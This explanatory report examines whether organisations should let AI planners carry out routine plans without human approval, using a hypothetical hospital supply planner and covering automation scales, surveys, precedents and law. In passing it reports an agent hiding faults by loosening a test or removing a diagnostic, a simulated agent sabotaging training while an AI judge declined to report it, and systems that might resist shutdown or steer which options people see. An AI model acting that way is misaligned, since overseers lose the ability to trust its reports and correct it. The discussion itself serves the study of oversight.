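# Letting an AI system carry out routine plans without human approval, and how that authority is limited

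## What it means to let an AI system decide without people

An AI planner is a computer system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal, called a plan, and can carry it out. A planner that manages a stockroom might read the stock records, forecast next week's use, pick a supplier, place the order and book the van. Stock-control programs have reordered goods at a fixed threshold for decades, but a programmer wrote the sequence in advance and the program only filled in the quantity. A planner puts the sequence together itself and may produce one that nobody foresaw.

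Whether an organisation should let such a system carry out routine plans without human approval is mostly a question about delegation. The planner's principal is the person or body whose authority it uses. The mandate is the written grant of that authority, including its limits, conditions and end date. A plan is routine if people have decided in advance that plans of its kind need no individual approval, whether or not it looks dull. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also linked AI agents, the wider group of AI systems that act through software tools, to delegation in a November 2026 speech. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he spoke of a "new age of delegation" but stressed that delegation itself is old, as is the risk that an agent's aims differ from its principal's.

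### Two supply plans

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group's AI planner issues 10,000 supply plans a month. For each plan, it chooses the items, their source, the transport and the delivery time.

On a Tuesday the planner forecasts that a surgical ward will run short of medium-sized gloves by Friday. It orders 40 boxes from the supplier that holds the group's contract, puts them on Thursday's regular van and sets delivery for six in the morning, before the ward gets busy. If the forecast is wrong, the ward has a crowded cupboard, or a nurse borrows a few boxes from next door. Someone can correct the mistake the same week for the price of a van trip.

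The same afternoon, the stock records show that one hospital is down to two vials of a drug that manufacturers cannot make fast enough. A sister hospital has twelve and has been using about one a week. The planner moves ten of them, leaving two, by the same van service and at about the same cost as the gloves. On a screen, both plans have the same four fields with ordinary entries, but this one takes stock from another hospital's shelf, and nobody can buy more of the drug that week at any price. If a patient who needs six vials arrives at the sister hospital the next morning, the planner has in effect decided which patients get treated, based on usage figures that did not yet include that patient.

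### Actions, plans and rules

A person could approve each action, such as releasing the ten vials or booking the van, each whole plan, or the rule under which the planner makes plans. The rule sets which items the planner may move, between which sites, up to what quantity and cost, and when it must stop and hand the matter to a named person (escalation). If each plan has five actions, again an invented figure, approving every action takes 50,000 decisions a month and approving every plan takes 10,000. A committee can approve the rule once and revise it every quarter.

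These approvals catch different errors. A clerk who approves the release of ten vials sees a correct drug name, a quantity that is in stock and a valid destination, so they find nothing wrong with that step. Someone who sees the whole plan can notice that it empties one hospital's shelf to fill another's, if they know the drug is scarce and have time to think. A rule that sends every transfer of a drug on the shortage list to a pharmacist will stop the plan at any hour, but if nobody has updated the list, a drug that became scarce last week will go through without the pharmacist's review.

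An organisation can stop approving actions and plans but still be in charge. Nobody at the hospital group checks the glove order, but people decided that the planner may order gloves from contracted suppliers, up to a set number of boxes. They can review the results and change that rule next month. Employers do much the same when they give a buyer a spending limit. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that Kate Jones, who heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, has compared agentic AI to an employee who works independently within a defined remit.

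How much control people keep depends on how tightly their rule limits the planner's choices. If a board approved the rule "keep every ward supplied at the lowest cost", the drug transfer would comply, but so would many worse plans. The board would have approved a goal and left the decisions to the planner. Control through rules also fails if the planner can change its own limits. It fails less noticeably if nobody checks the results, because people then won't find out that they wrote a bad rule.

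### Before, during or after

Deciding when a person gets involved is separate from deciding what that person approves. Under prior approval, which many writers call a human in the loop, a person must agree before a plan or action goes ahead. Under supervision by exception, or a human on the loop, plans go ahead unless a person steps in, so the ten vials would travel unless the pharmacist on duty read the notice and stopped the plan before the van left. Under full delegation, people cannot stop an individual plan, but they set the mandate, read the records afterwards and can withdraw the authority.

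One organisation can use all of these arrangements at once. The hospital group might fully delegate orders for gloves, supervise orders for costly implants by exception, and require prior approval for orders of scarce drugs.

The popular labels don't have fixed meanings, though. At the London conference that Mondaq covered, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" to mean that the agent takes no binding action without sign-off. He reserved "human in the loop" for a person who makes the decision with the agent and can redirect it midway. A buyer who finds "human in the loop" in a contract still has to ask who must do what before a plan goes ahead.

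### Scales of automation

Engineers have graded this division of labour since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how operators work remote undersea vehicles and manipulators with a computer doing part of the job, and proposed a ten-level scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in the form that later writers mostly use. Below is a paraphrase of that version, with the matching form of human involvement beside each level.

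| Level | What the computer does | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | People decide and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | People decide |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | People decide |
| 4 | Recommends one | People decide |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person agrees | Prior approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a set time | Supervision by exception |
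| 7 | Carries it out and always reports afterwards | Full delegation |
| 8 | Carries it out and reports if someone asks | Full delegation |
| 9 | Carries it out and reports if it selects the case for reporting | Full delegation |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to people | Full delegation |

Levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens when nobody answers. If the pharmacist is at lunch, the vials stay where they are under level 5 but are sent out under level 6. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ in what people find out, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to govern the system by rules. At level 7, the hospital group gets a report on every one of its 10,000 monthly plans (an invented number). At level 9, the planner chooses which plans to report, so its overseers cannot correct a rule if they never see its results.

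Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions instead of ranking it on a single ladder: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each can run anywhere from manual to automatic. The hospital planner could gather stock counts and forecast demand with no human help, choose glove orders by itself, only recommend transfers of scarce drugs, and leave the loading to porters. To judge how far to automate each function, Parasuraman and colleagues first considered the mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill of the people who remain, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes. They put people first because automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them. A pharmacist who used to decide every transfer and now sees only escalated ones has a harder job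 and gets less practice at it.

Neither version of the scale accounts for the person who wrote the rule. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean that people have less control, though the scale can be read that way. A hospital group that runs glove orders at level 7 under a tight rule may well have more control over them than one that stays at level 5 and has a clerk approve every order with little scrutiny.

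In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the role the user still has.

1. An operator does the planning, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning, and can edit the agent's plan or take over its work.
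3. A consultant reviews the plan and asks for changes, but the agent leads and the user may have no means of taking over.
4. An approver sees the plan for information only. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, and otherwise hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

People approve the plan at level 3 but only selected actions at level 4. The list of those actions is a rule that somebody sets in advance. A hospital planner that runs alone except for drugs on the shortage list belongs at level 4. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions, which would include those about gloves but not the drug transfer. They leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about, and they worry that users who only grant approvals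 will stop reading what they approve. Their level 5 goes further than full delegation in an organisation needs to, because their observer can only shut the agent down, whereas a principal can amend the mandate and let the planner continue.

Their most important point in practice is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can make a very capable agent wait for consent at every step, or let a modest one run alone on a narrow task. So a supplier who shows that a planner is good at its job has not yet shown that it should work without approval. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which an agent's tools extend or restrict. A planner with access only to the glove catalogue might run unsupervised for months and do little harm, while one with access to the pharmacy could do great harm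 between two requests for approval.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, also covers one by Morris and colleagues. At level 2 of that scale, the AI is a "consultant" that takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scale and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. A firm that confuses the scales could therefore apply the wrong controls.

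### How common it is

Estimates of how many organisations have delegated decisions in this way vary widely. The most informative for a single sector come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. According to the breakdown in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms, carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%, and had conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions, at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because a firm can run several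 kinds of agent.

The law firm Lewis Silkin reads these results as caution about handing over significant authority. That reading is clearly right for high-impact decisions. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that fewer than 10% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans. The 46% suggests less caution, however, because where an agent executes actions within predefined rules, people have presumably approved the rules and not each action. Some of these agents may be old-fashioned automation under a new name, since the category does not separate an agent that composes a whole plan from a program that performs one permitted step. The share of firms that let a planner carry out routine plans is probably well above 2%, but it cannot be determined from the published categories.

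People who govern an AI system by rules need to monitor what those rules produce. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey firms had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

Legal 500 points out that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Comparisons with earlier rounds can also mislead. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that one in 50 AI use cases in the 2024 round involved fully autonomous decisions. That is also 2%, but of use cases rather than firms, so the matching figures do not show that nothing changed in two years.

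Other surveys report far higher numbers. CIO Dive cites a June report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, against the Bank's 2%, a gap that suggests the two surveys defined autonomy differently. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. EY is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, and its respondents described their own organisations.

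Some regulators already accept that people need not approve everything an AI system does. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026, and found that 30% were using agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that the regulator wants controls proportionate to an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not prescribe human approval of every output or action. Firms in London have argued for a similar approach. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms, at meetings in late 2025, wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms would save money if fewer decisions needed a person.

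## Arguments for and against removing human approval

The most widely applicable of the better arguments for removing human approval is based on how few plans a person can read carefully. Saving on staff is a weak reason to stop approving an AI planner's work, because the organisation also has to pay for the mistakes its staff would have caught.

### Attention is scarce

Some plans need careful review far more than others, so an organisation that requires approval for everything spends most of its reviewers' time on plans that hardly need it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clerk at the hypothetical hospital group spends two minutes checking each of its 10,000 monthly supply plans, or 333 hours in total. If 200 of those plans move scarce drugs, a pharmacist could spend 100 minutes on each in the same time.

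Prior approval is worth its cost for a given type of plan if

*b* × *c* × *H* > *R* + *D* + *F*

Here *b* is the share of plans that are bad, *c* is the catch rate (the share of bad plans that the reviewer stops) and *H* is the harm a bad plan does. On the other side, *R* is the cost of review, *D* is the cost of delay and *F* is the expected cost of false blocks, which are sound plans the reviewer stops by mistake. If 1% of glove orders are bad, the clerk catches half of them and each bad order wastes £20, review saves an average of 10p per order and costs about £1 in wages. For a scarce-drug transfer with the same error and catch rates but £50,000 of harm, review saves an average of £250. These figures are invented too, but the gap is so wide that better estimates would be unlikely to close it.

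Approving everything may also make each approval worse. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers stop reading. *The Interposition Problem*, a 2026 post by Stefano Valente on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raise the same concern. If they are right, *c* falls as the number of approvals rises, and having to approve glove orders makes people review drug transfers less carefully.

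The time saved by removing approval isn't necessarily spent on harder cases. A hospital group that stops checking glove orders may simply cut the clerk's post, which gives its pharmacists no extra time. The argument for removing approval also assumes that someone can identify the routine plans in advance, but a person who reads every plan sometimes notices that one in a routine category is unusual. An organisation can address both problems by committing the saved hours to harder cases and having someone read a random sample of the routine plans. If it does neither, its argument is about saving money.

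### Some plans lose their value while they wait

In an invented case, a hospital group's approvals desk receives 10,000 plans a month, or about 57 an hour over 176 working hours. A clerk who checks 30 an hour falls 27 further behind every hour, and soon gloves due on Thursday's van don't go out until the following week. The ward runs short even though the planner, the clerk and the supplier all did their jobs correctly.

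One could reply that the delay is only a staffing problem, and that a second clerk would remove most of it. Haste is also risky, because when a plan has to go out in minutes, nobody has time to stop it if it is wrong.

That reply works for only some delays. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover on Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so hiring more people would not let anyone on Earth approve each turn of the wheels. The hospital, however, could remove its delays by paying for more staff. For plans like the hospital's, the argument from time is part of the argument from attention, because the delay adds to *D*, which the organisation has to compare with what the check catches.

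### A written rule is easier to test

A rule gives the same answer to the same case, whatever the time of day or workload. If the hospital group proposes that no transfer may leave a site with less than two weeks' stock, the group can first test the rule on last year's transfers and count how many it would have stopped. An auditor can read the rule, find the cases it handles badly and propose a change. To audit the judgements of forty clerks, she would have to reconstruct each clerk's reasons, most of which were never written down.

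However, testing a rule does not test the planner that works under it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept that hunger, mood and lack of sleep don't make AI agents inconsistent, as they do people. But they say that the large language models behind most recent agents can treat similar situations differently, and that this variation grows as the agent gets more control. They add that consistency can be unfair if treating everyone the same leaves people who need more help worse off.

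Rules also have gaps. The drug transfer described earlier left exactly two weeks' stock behind, so the rules would allow the plan. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, explains that economists who study contracts start from the fact that nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so what matters is who has the right to decide when something unforeseen happens.

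Defenders of rules have a good answer to the concern about the language model. Ordinary software, separate from the planner, can apply the two-week limit to every plan as consistently as they claim, however the model arrived at the plan. They have only a partial answer to the concern about the gap, because the planner's choices within the limit are less consistent, and the rule and last year's records provide little information about those choices.

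### Institutions already work this way

Boards approve budgets and leave the purchases to managers, and a hospital's drugs committee approves a list of medicines and leaves the prescriptions to doctors. Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation to someone who knows more than the person delegating, explains how that person, the principal, keeps control in such cases by specifying the authorised actions, requiring reports and setting constraints that make it possible to detect and correct deviations. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the theory's vocabulary applies well to AI agents.

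Delegating to an AI planner takes more work than delegating to an employee, at least at the start. A new hospital buyer learns from colleagues, in casual conversation as much as in training, not to strip a small site of supplies to fill a large one, so nobody needs to put it in her contract. For an AI agent, people have to write such considerations down beforehand, in a form that the agent can follow and that they can inspect later.

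The theory also assumes that a single principal decides how to delegate, but *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that public bodies often delegate through vendors' products and standard tools that reduce their control. A hospital that must ask its supplier to change its planner's limits has less control over them than a board has over a budget it approves. The budget precedent therefore supports delegation only where the organisation can write, read and change the rule itself.

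### Power grids

Supporters of delegation often point out that computers already make consequential plans, and the electricity grid is their best example. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT runs a program called security-constrained economic dispatch every five minutes. According to ESIG, an association of energy-system specialists, the program scans the system afresh and finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the transmission network. Power plants then receive their instructions. ERCOT's training slides, *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), show that the dispatch program also deploys some kinds of reserve power and automatic frequency controls deploy others, but one kind, from plants that are switched off but can start at short notice, is deployed only on an operator's instruction.

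PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, is a weaker precedent for removing approval. Its dispatch program also starts a new calculation, or case, automatically every five minutes. But PJM (2020) said in an October presentation that dispatchers approve the cases manually and at their own discretion, and it distinguished running a case from approving it in a July filing to the federal energy regulator (PJM, 2020). In *EMS*, an introduction for PJM's members, Shah (2024) reports that a case takes about a minute and a half to solve, up to half a minute to display, two to two and a half minutes to review and three seconds to approve.

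June training slides from PJM (2020) show that dispatchers choose between a base case and two alternatives that shift output down or up, rather than just approving one plan. They pick the one that will keep supply and demand in balance given the current state of the transmission lines. A dispatcher can tell whether the answer suits conditions that the program may have estimated incorrectly, even though nobody could redo the calculation in two minutes.

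PJM's practice shows that a person can approve plans in advance even on a five-minute cycle, provided that the operator pays for a trained dispatcher at every hour of the day. Power grids in general therefore don't prove that fast planning leaves no time for human approval. Few hospitals, however, would pay for round-the-clock staff to approve plans for supplying gloves.

### Spacecraft

The other common precedent is NASA's Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes its planner as the first automatic one to operate in interplanetary space. Ground controllers normally wrote long, timed sequences of commands. With Remote Agent, they sent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and the software planned and carried out the steps, diagnosed faults and made a new plan when one failed.

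*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how much work it took before anyone would allow Remote Agent to carry out plans without human approval. Engineers encoded the spacecraft's operating rules in the software. They ran hundreds of test variations on cheap simulators and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. They saved the scarce, realistic test equipment for the expected scenarios and safety checks. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault-protection software, could shut Remote Agent off completely.

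Remote Agent still went wrong on the second day, 18 May, when the team saw at about seven in the morning that it had not ended a burn of the ion engine as planned. Two parts of its program were each waiting for the other, a deadlock that had never occurred on the ground despite thousands of opportunities. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met. They designed and tested a six-hour scenario overnight, ran it that Friday and met the remaining objectives. The mission's managers allowed the new scenario but refused to upload the fix for the deadlock because they thought the team had not tested the fix enough.

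*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the official announcement by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, accurately reports the success of a trial. The Remote Agent software had control for 35 hours in total, as MIT Technology Review reported, and its developers watched it around the clock. The experiment is a precedent for a well-prepared test with a reliable off-switch, but it does not show that NASA has trusted planning software to run spacecraft unsupervised ever since. The AutoNav system on the Perseverance rover is closer to routine delegation. It steers around obstacles by itself, but only between points that human planners on Earth have set.

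### Whether the precedents extend to language models

In December 2025 engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a general-purpose AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to plan two drives for Perseverance. Claude analysed orbital images and slope maps, then set the waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the route as the AI's work "without the input of human route planners".

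That phrase could mislead a reader looking for a precedent. Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples at one narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover drivers divided the route more finely. They also ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. The engineers estimated that the method would halve their planning time with people still approving the plan, but that figure comes from the company that sells the model.

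The drives do suggest how an organisation could come to rely on a language model's plans. The engineers did not have to know how Claude reasoned, because they could check its route against a detailed simulation of the machine that would follow it. Texas's list of constraints provides a similar check. Hospitals can check a glove order against a contract, a price and a delivery slot, but they have no simulation that could show whether to move ten vials from one hospital to another.

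People also agreed in advance on the objective of the grid's planner, which is to run the cheapest safe combination of power plants. A hospital that only tells a language-model agent to keep the wards supplied leaves the agent to decide much of what counts as a good outcome. The precedents therefore give reasonable support for delegating plans that have a clear objective, measurable limits and an independent check, whatever kind of software makes them. A dispatch program's success is very little reason to trust a general-purpose agent, and Remote Agent's deadlock shows that even narrow, heavily tested planners can fail in ways that nobody has seen before.

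### One flaw in thousands of plans

A planner makes all of its plans with the same software and often from the same data, so one flaw may affect them all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the hospital group's 10,000 monthly plans has a 1% chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, the group gets about 100 bad plans a month and rarely more than 130. If the only source of error is instead a shared flaw with a 1% chance of appearing in any month, all 10,000 plans are bad in one month out of 100, on average, and none are bad in the other months. Both cases average 100 bad plans a month, but hospitals that can cope with about 100 every month could not cope with 10,000 at once.

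People share flaws too. Forty clerks who trained on the same manual and read the same wrong stock figure will make the same mistake. A software flaw is easier to fix, because engineers can correct it once for every future plan, whereas retraining forty clerks takes months and doesn't always work.

The advantage depends on somebody noticing flaws. At 10,000 plans a month, a flaw that goes undetected for three days affects about 1,000 plans. A hospital can return surplus gloves, but it can't recover a drug that patients have already received. So this objection is weak against delegating plans that people monitor closely and can undo, and very strong against delegating the rest. It also doesn't justify having a clerk approve every plan, because a clerk who sees the same wrong stock figure as the planner will approve the plan.

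### Choices that look like routine

Some plans affect who gets what in ways that aren't obvious. If the planner always loads the van for the largest hospital first, the smallest one always gets its deliveries last. Each delivery arrives within the permitted window and no single plan breaks a rule, but together the plans amount to a policy on whose patients wait, which the hospital group never adopted.

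de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, call this kind of influence selection power. An agent has it if it controls which of the permitted options people see and how it presents them. They point out that every option an agent presents can pass every check while the results still drift away from what the principal wanted, because the checks apply only to options that the agent chose to present. To study this they assume an agent that knows the rules and exploits any freedom to get more of what it is optimising for. That is a sensible assumption for testing a defence, but it doesn't show that ordinary supply planners behave in this way. The van example needs no such agent, only a sorting order that no one thought about.

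Human approval offers less protection than it seems to, because the approver sees a single plan, which is fine by itself, but not the alternatives that the planner left out. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on an old distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs what the system proposes may have only formal authority. Human planners have unspoken priorities too, and a hospital that has to write a rule for its planner may discover that its smallest site has had the lowest priority for years.

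Still, a person who applies an unfair habit can hear a complaint and make an exception the same day, while a planner without a suitable escalation route will repeat the pattern until someone compares results across sites. As far as fairness is concerned, removing approval is therefore safe only if someone makes that comparison regularly and people decide who gets priority before the planner does so by default.

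### Small grants that add up

Delegating glove orders is reasonable, and so perhaps is delegating linen, then laboratory supplies, then the staff rota. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that a long series of such steps could erode human influence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to function. As AI replaces that work, the systems need people less, which weakens a source of influence that most of us have never had to think about. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them.

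The same thing can happen in a hospital. A porter who thinks it's wrong to empty a small site's drug cupboard can object or refuse. Managers have to take that into account because they need porters, but they don't need the same cooperation from an AI planner.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, because firms that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that give it up. They also expect drift in one part of society to speed up drift in others, as when companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politics. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and every planner followed its mandate perfectly.

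The argument that routine delegation, such as letting an AI system order gloves, could lead to the disempowerment of humanity depends on many steps, and critics have questioned several of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment, but only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Temporary or revisable grants of authority don't meet that condition, and most institutions keep the power to change the rules when they delegate.

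That is a good answer as long as the organisation can still withdraw the authority in practice. A clause may let a hospital group withdraw the planner's authority tomorrow, but the group will struggle to use it if no one left there knows how to plan deliveries for 10,000 orders a month. Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive on this smaller point, which doesn't depend on their forecast for civilisation. Limiting each grant of authority doesn't limit the total, so someone has to track what the organisation has delegated and whether people could still take it back. Even in their view, mandatory approval would not solve the larger problem. They recommend human oversight for critical decisions but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will have strong incentives to get around them.

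### Nothing for the machine to lose

A hospital buyer who takes all of another hospital's drug stock to improve her own figures may lose her job, and her employer trusts her partly because she knows this. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this kind of trust does not extend to AI. Engineers can retrain a system, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career or professional standing to protect, and the consequences of its mistakes fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this accountability asymmetry.

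DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic, but either change might hide the fault the scientists needed to see. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows they may suffer for it later. The agent may well predict that the change will hide a problem, but it has no personal reason to hold back.

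One objection is that nobody punishes an autopilot either. Society holds the airline and the manufacturer responsible, and they make sure that the autopilot works. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this, but he answers that liability (discussed later in this report) mostly arrives after the harm, so the organisation has to turn its own fear of consequences into controls that operate before the planner acts. He also considers whether designers could give AI systems something to lose, but thinks this could backfire, because a system with a stake in its own survival might hide its defects or resist a shutdown.

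His remedy is never to let the process that proposes an action be its only approver and auditor. The reviewer doesn't always have to be a person, but it must be independent, and a second AI model might not be. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which one AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because the judge shared the objection.

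Taken this far, DeBardeleben's argument supports independent checks that grow stricter with the possible harm, and he says he is not against all use of autonomous systems. It would justify a human approver for every plan only if the threat of sanctions made that approver careful, and he offers no measurements of this effect. Applying his argument badly could create the "moral crumple zone" that *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against, in which a person has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there only to absorb the blame. A clerk with two minutes to review each plan could easily end up in that position.

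### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news coverage, grouped the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and considered how each changes as an agent becomes more autonomous. They concluded that risks to people increase as people give up more control, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would make up for those risks.

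Their definition of full autonomy is narrow, covering only the highest of five levels. At the first level, the system processes text without affecting what the program does next. At the second, a model chooses which path the program takes, and at the third it picks tools and their inputs. At the fourth, it decides which functions to run, in what order and when to stop, but people still decide which functions exist. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond the constraints that people have set.

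A hospital planner that can search a catalogue, order from contracted suppliers and book a van belongs at the fourth level, even if nobody approves its plans, so the proposed ban doesn't cover it. The ban would apply if the same planner could write and run a program to get into the pharmacy's records. Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on how people are involved.

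Their general reasoning applies to more than the ban. If every increase in autonomy adds risk, then delegating glove orders adds some too, and supporters of delegating them should have to show that the benefit is worth the risk. This is a fair demand, but the scale measures what a system is able to do, whether or not a person approves its actions first. In the Mars drives, for example, Claude wrote the rover's commands in a programming language, and engineers checked them before the rover moved.

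Mitchell and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from 1980, when computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the false alarm. This is a strong reason to keep human judgement wherever a mistake would be catastrophic and final, and to give the people involved a second source of information. It has little bearing on minor mistakes that are easy to correct, such as overstocking gloves.

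Some people favour full autonomy because a very capable AI could make up for human error or help to solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Opponents of full autonomy reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems. An organisation can fully accept this and still let an AI planner order gloves without approval, because the organisation sets the limits and can end the arrangement.

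### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute is about facts that an organisation can investigate. It can plant known errors among its plans and measure how many its approvers stop. It can find out whether the planner's mistakes occur one at a time or in batches, how many days pass before anyone notices a batch, and whether the hours the planner saved went to the pharmacist or were cut from the budget. It can also ask staff to run a day's deliveries without the planner, which is a fairer test of whether the delegation can be reversed than any contract clause. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that competition will force cautious firms to give up oversight is also a factual claim, but no single hospital could test it.

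Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Two boards could agree that a planner causes the same average harm as the clerks, but through rare disasters rather than frequent small harms, and one might reject it while the other accepted it. They could also disagree about what belongs in *H*. Accountants can estimate the cost of a missed operation, but people may disagree about whether always serving a small hospital last is unjust or simply an efficient delivery route.

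Some people also think that a patient is owed a human decision about a scarce drug, even if the planner would choose at least as well. Valente argues similarly that some actions, including medical decisions with irreversible physical effects, should stay with people however capable the AI becomes and even if the user consents to delegate them. Someone who cares only about outcomes would want to see the error rates before deciding whether to delegate. Both views lead to the same decision about glove orders, so a board can delegate those without settling the question, but it would have to settle it before delegating the decision about the ten vials.

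## Decisions the law reserves for a person

Whether a hospital owes a patient a human decision about a scarce drug is partly a legal question, and legislators in several countries have already settled some of it. Someone drafting a mandate for an AI planner can ask four questions to find out what the law lets them delegate.

1. Does the decision have legal or similarly serious effects on a person?
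2. Does a statute require human judgement?
3. Does the principal have the power to delegate the decision at all?
4. If the law allows automation, what safeguards must come with it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because most laws on automated decisions apply only to decisions that seriously affect individuals, and most supply plans don't. A plan that affects no one seriously can still fail a later question if a statute reserves the decision for an official or the principal has no power to delegate it. The answers below describe the law in December 2026. The hypothetical hospital group isn't set in a particular country, so its two plans can be tested against several countries' laws.

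### Serious effects on an individual

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Withdrawing someone's benefits has a legal effect. Article 22 can also cover a private company's decision, such as rejecting an online credit application, which the GDPR's preamble lists as an example.

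An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A decision that uses health data or other sensitive data may be automated only with explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, and in either case with safeguards. A contract to treat patients would therefore not be enough to let a hospital's software choose between them based on their medical records.

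The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 broadly in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the scoring worked, SCHUFA outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the agency reached the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. They also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes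 it, although the article is worded as a personal right.

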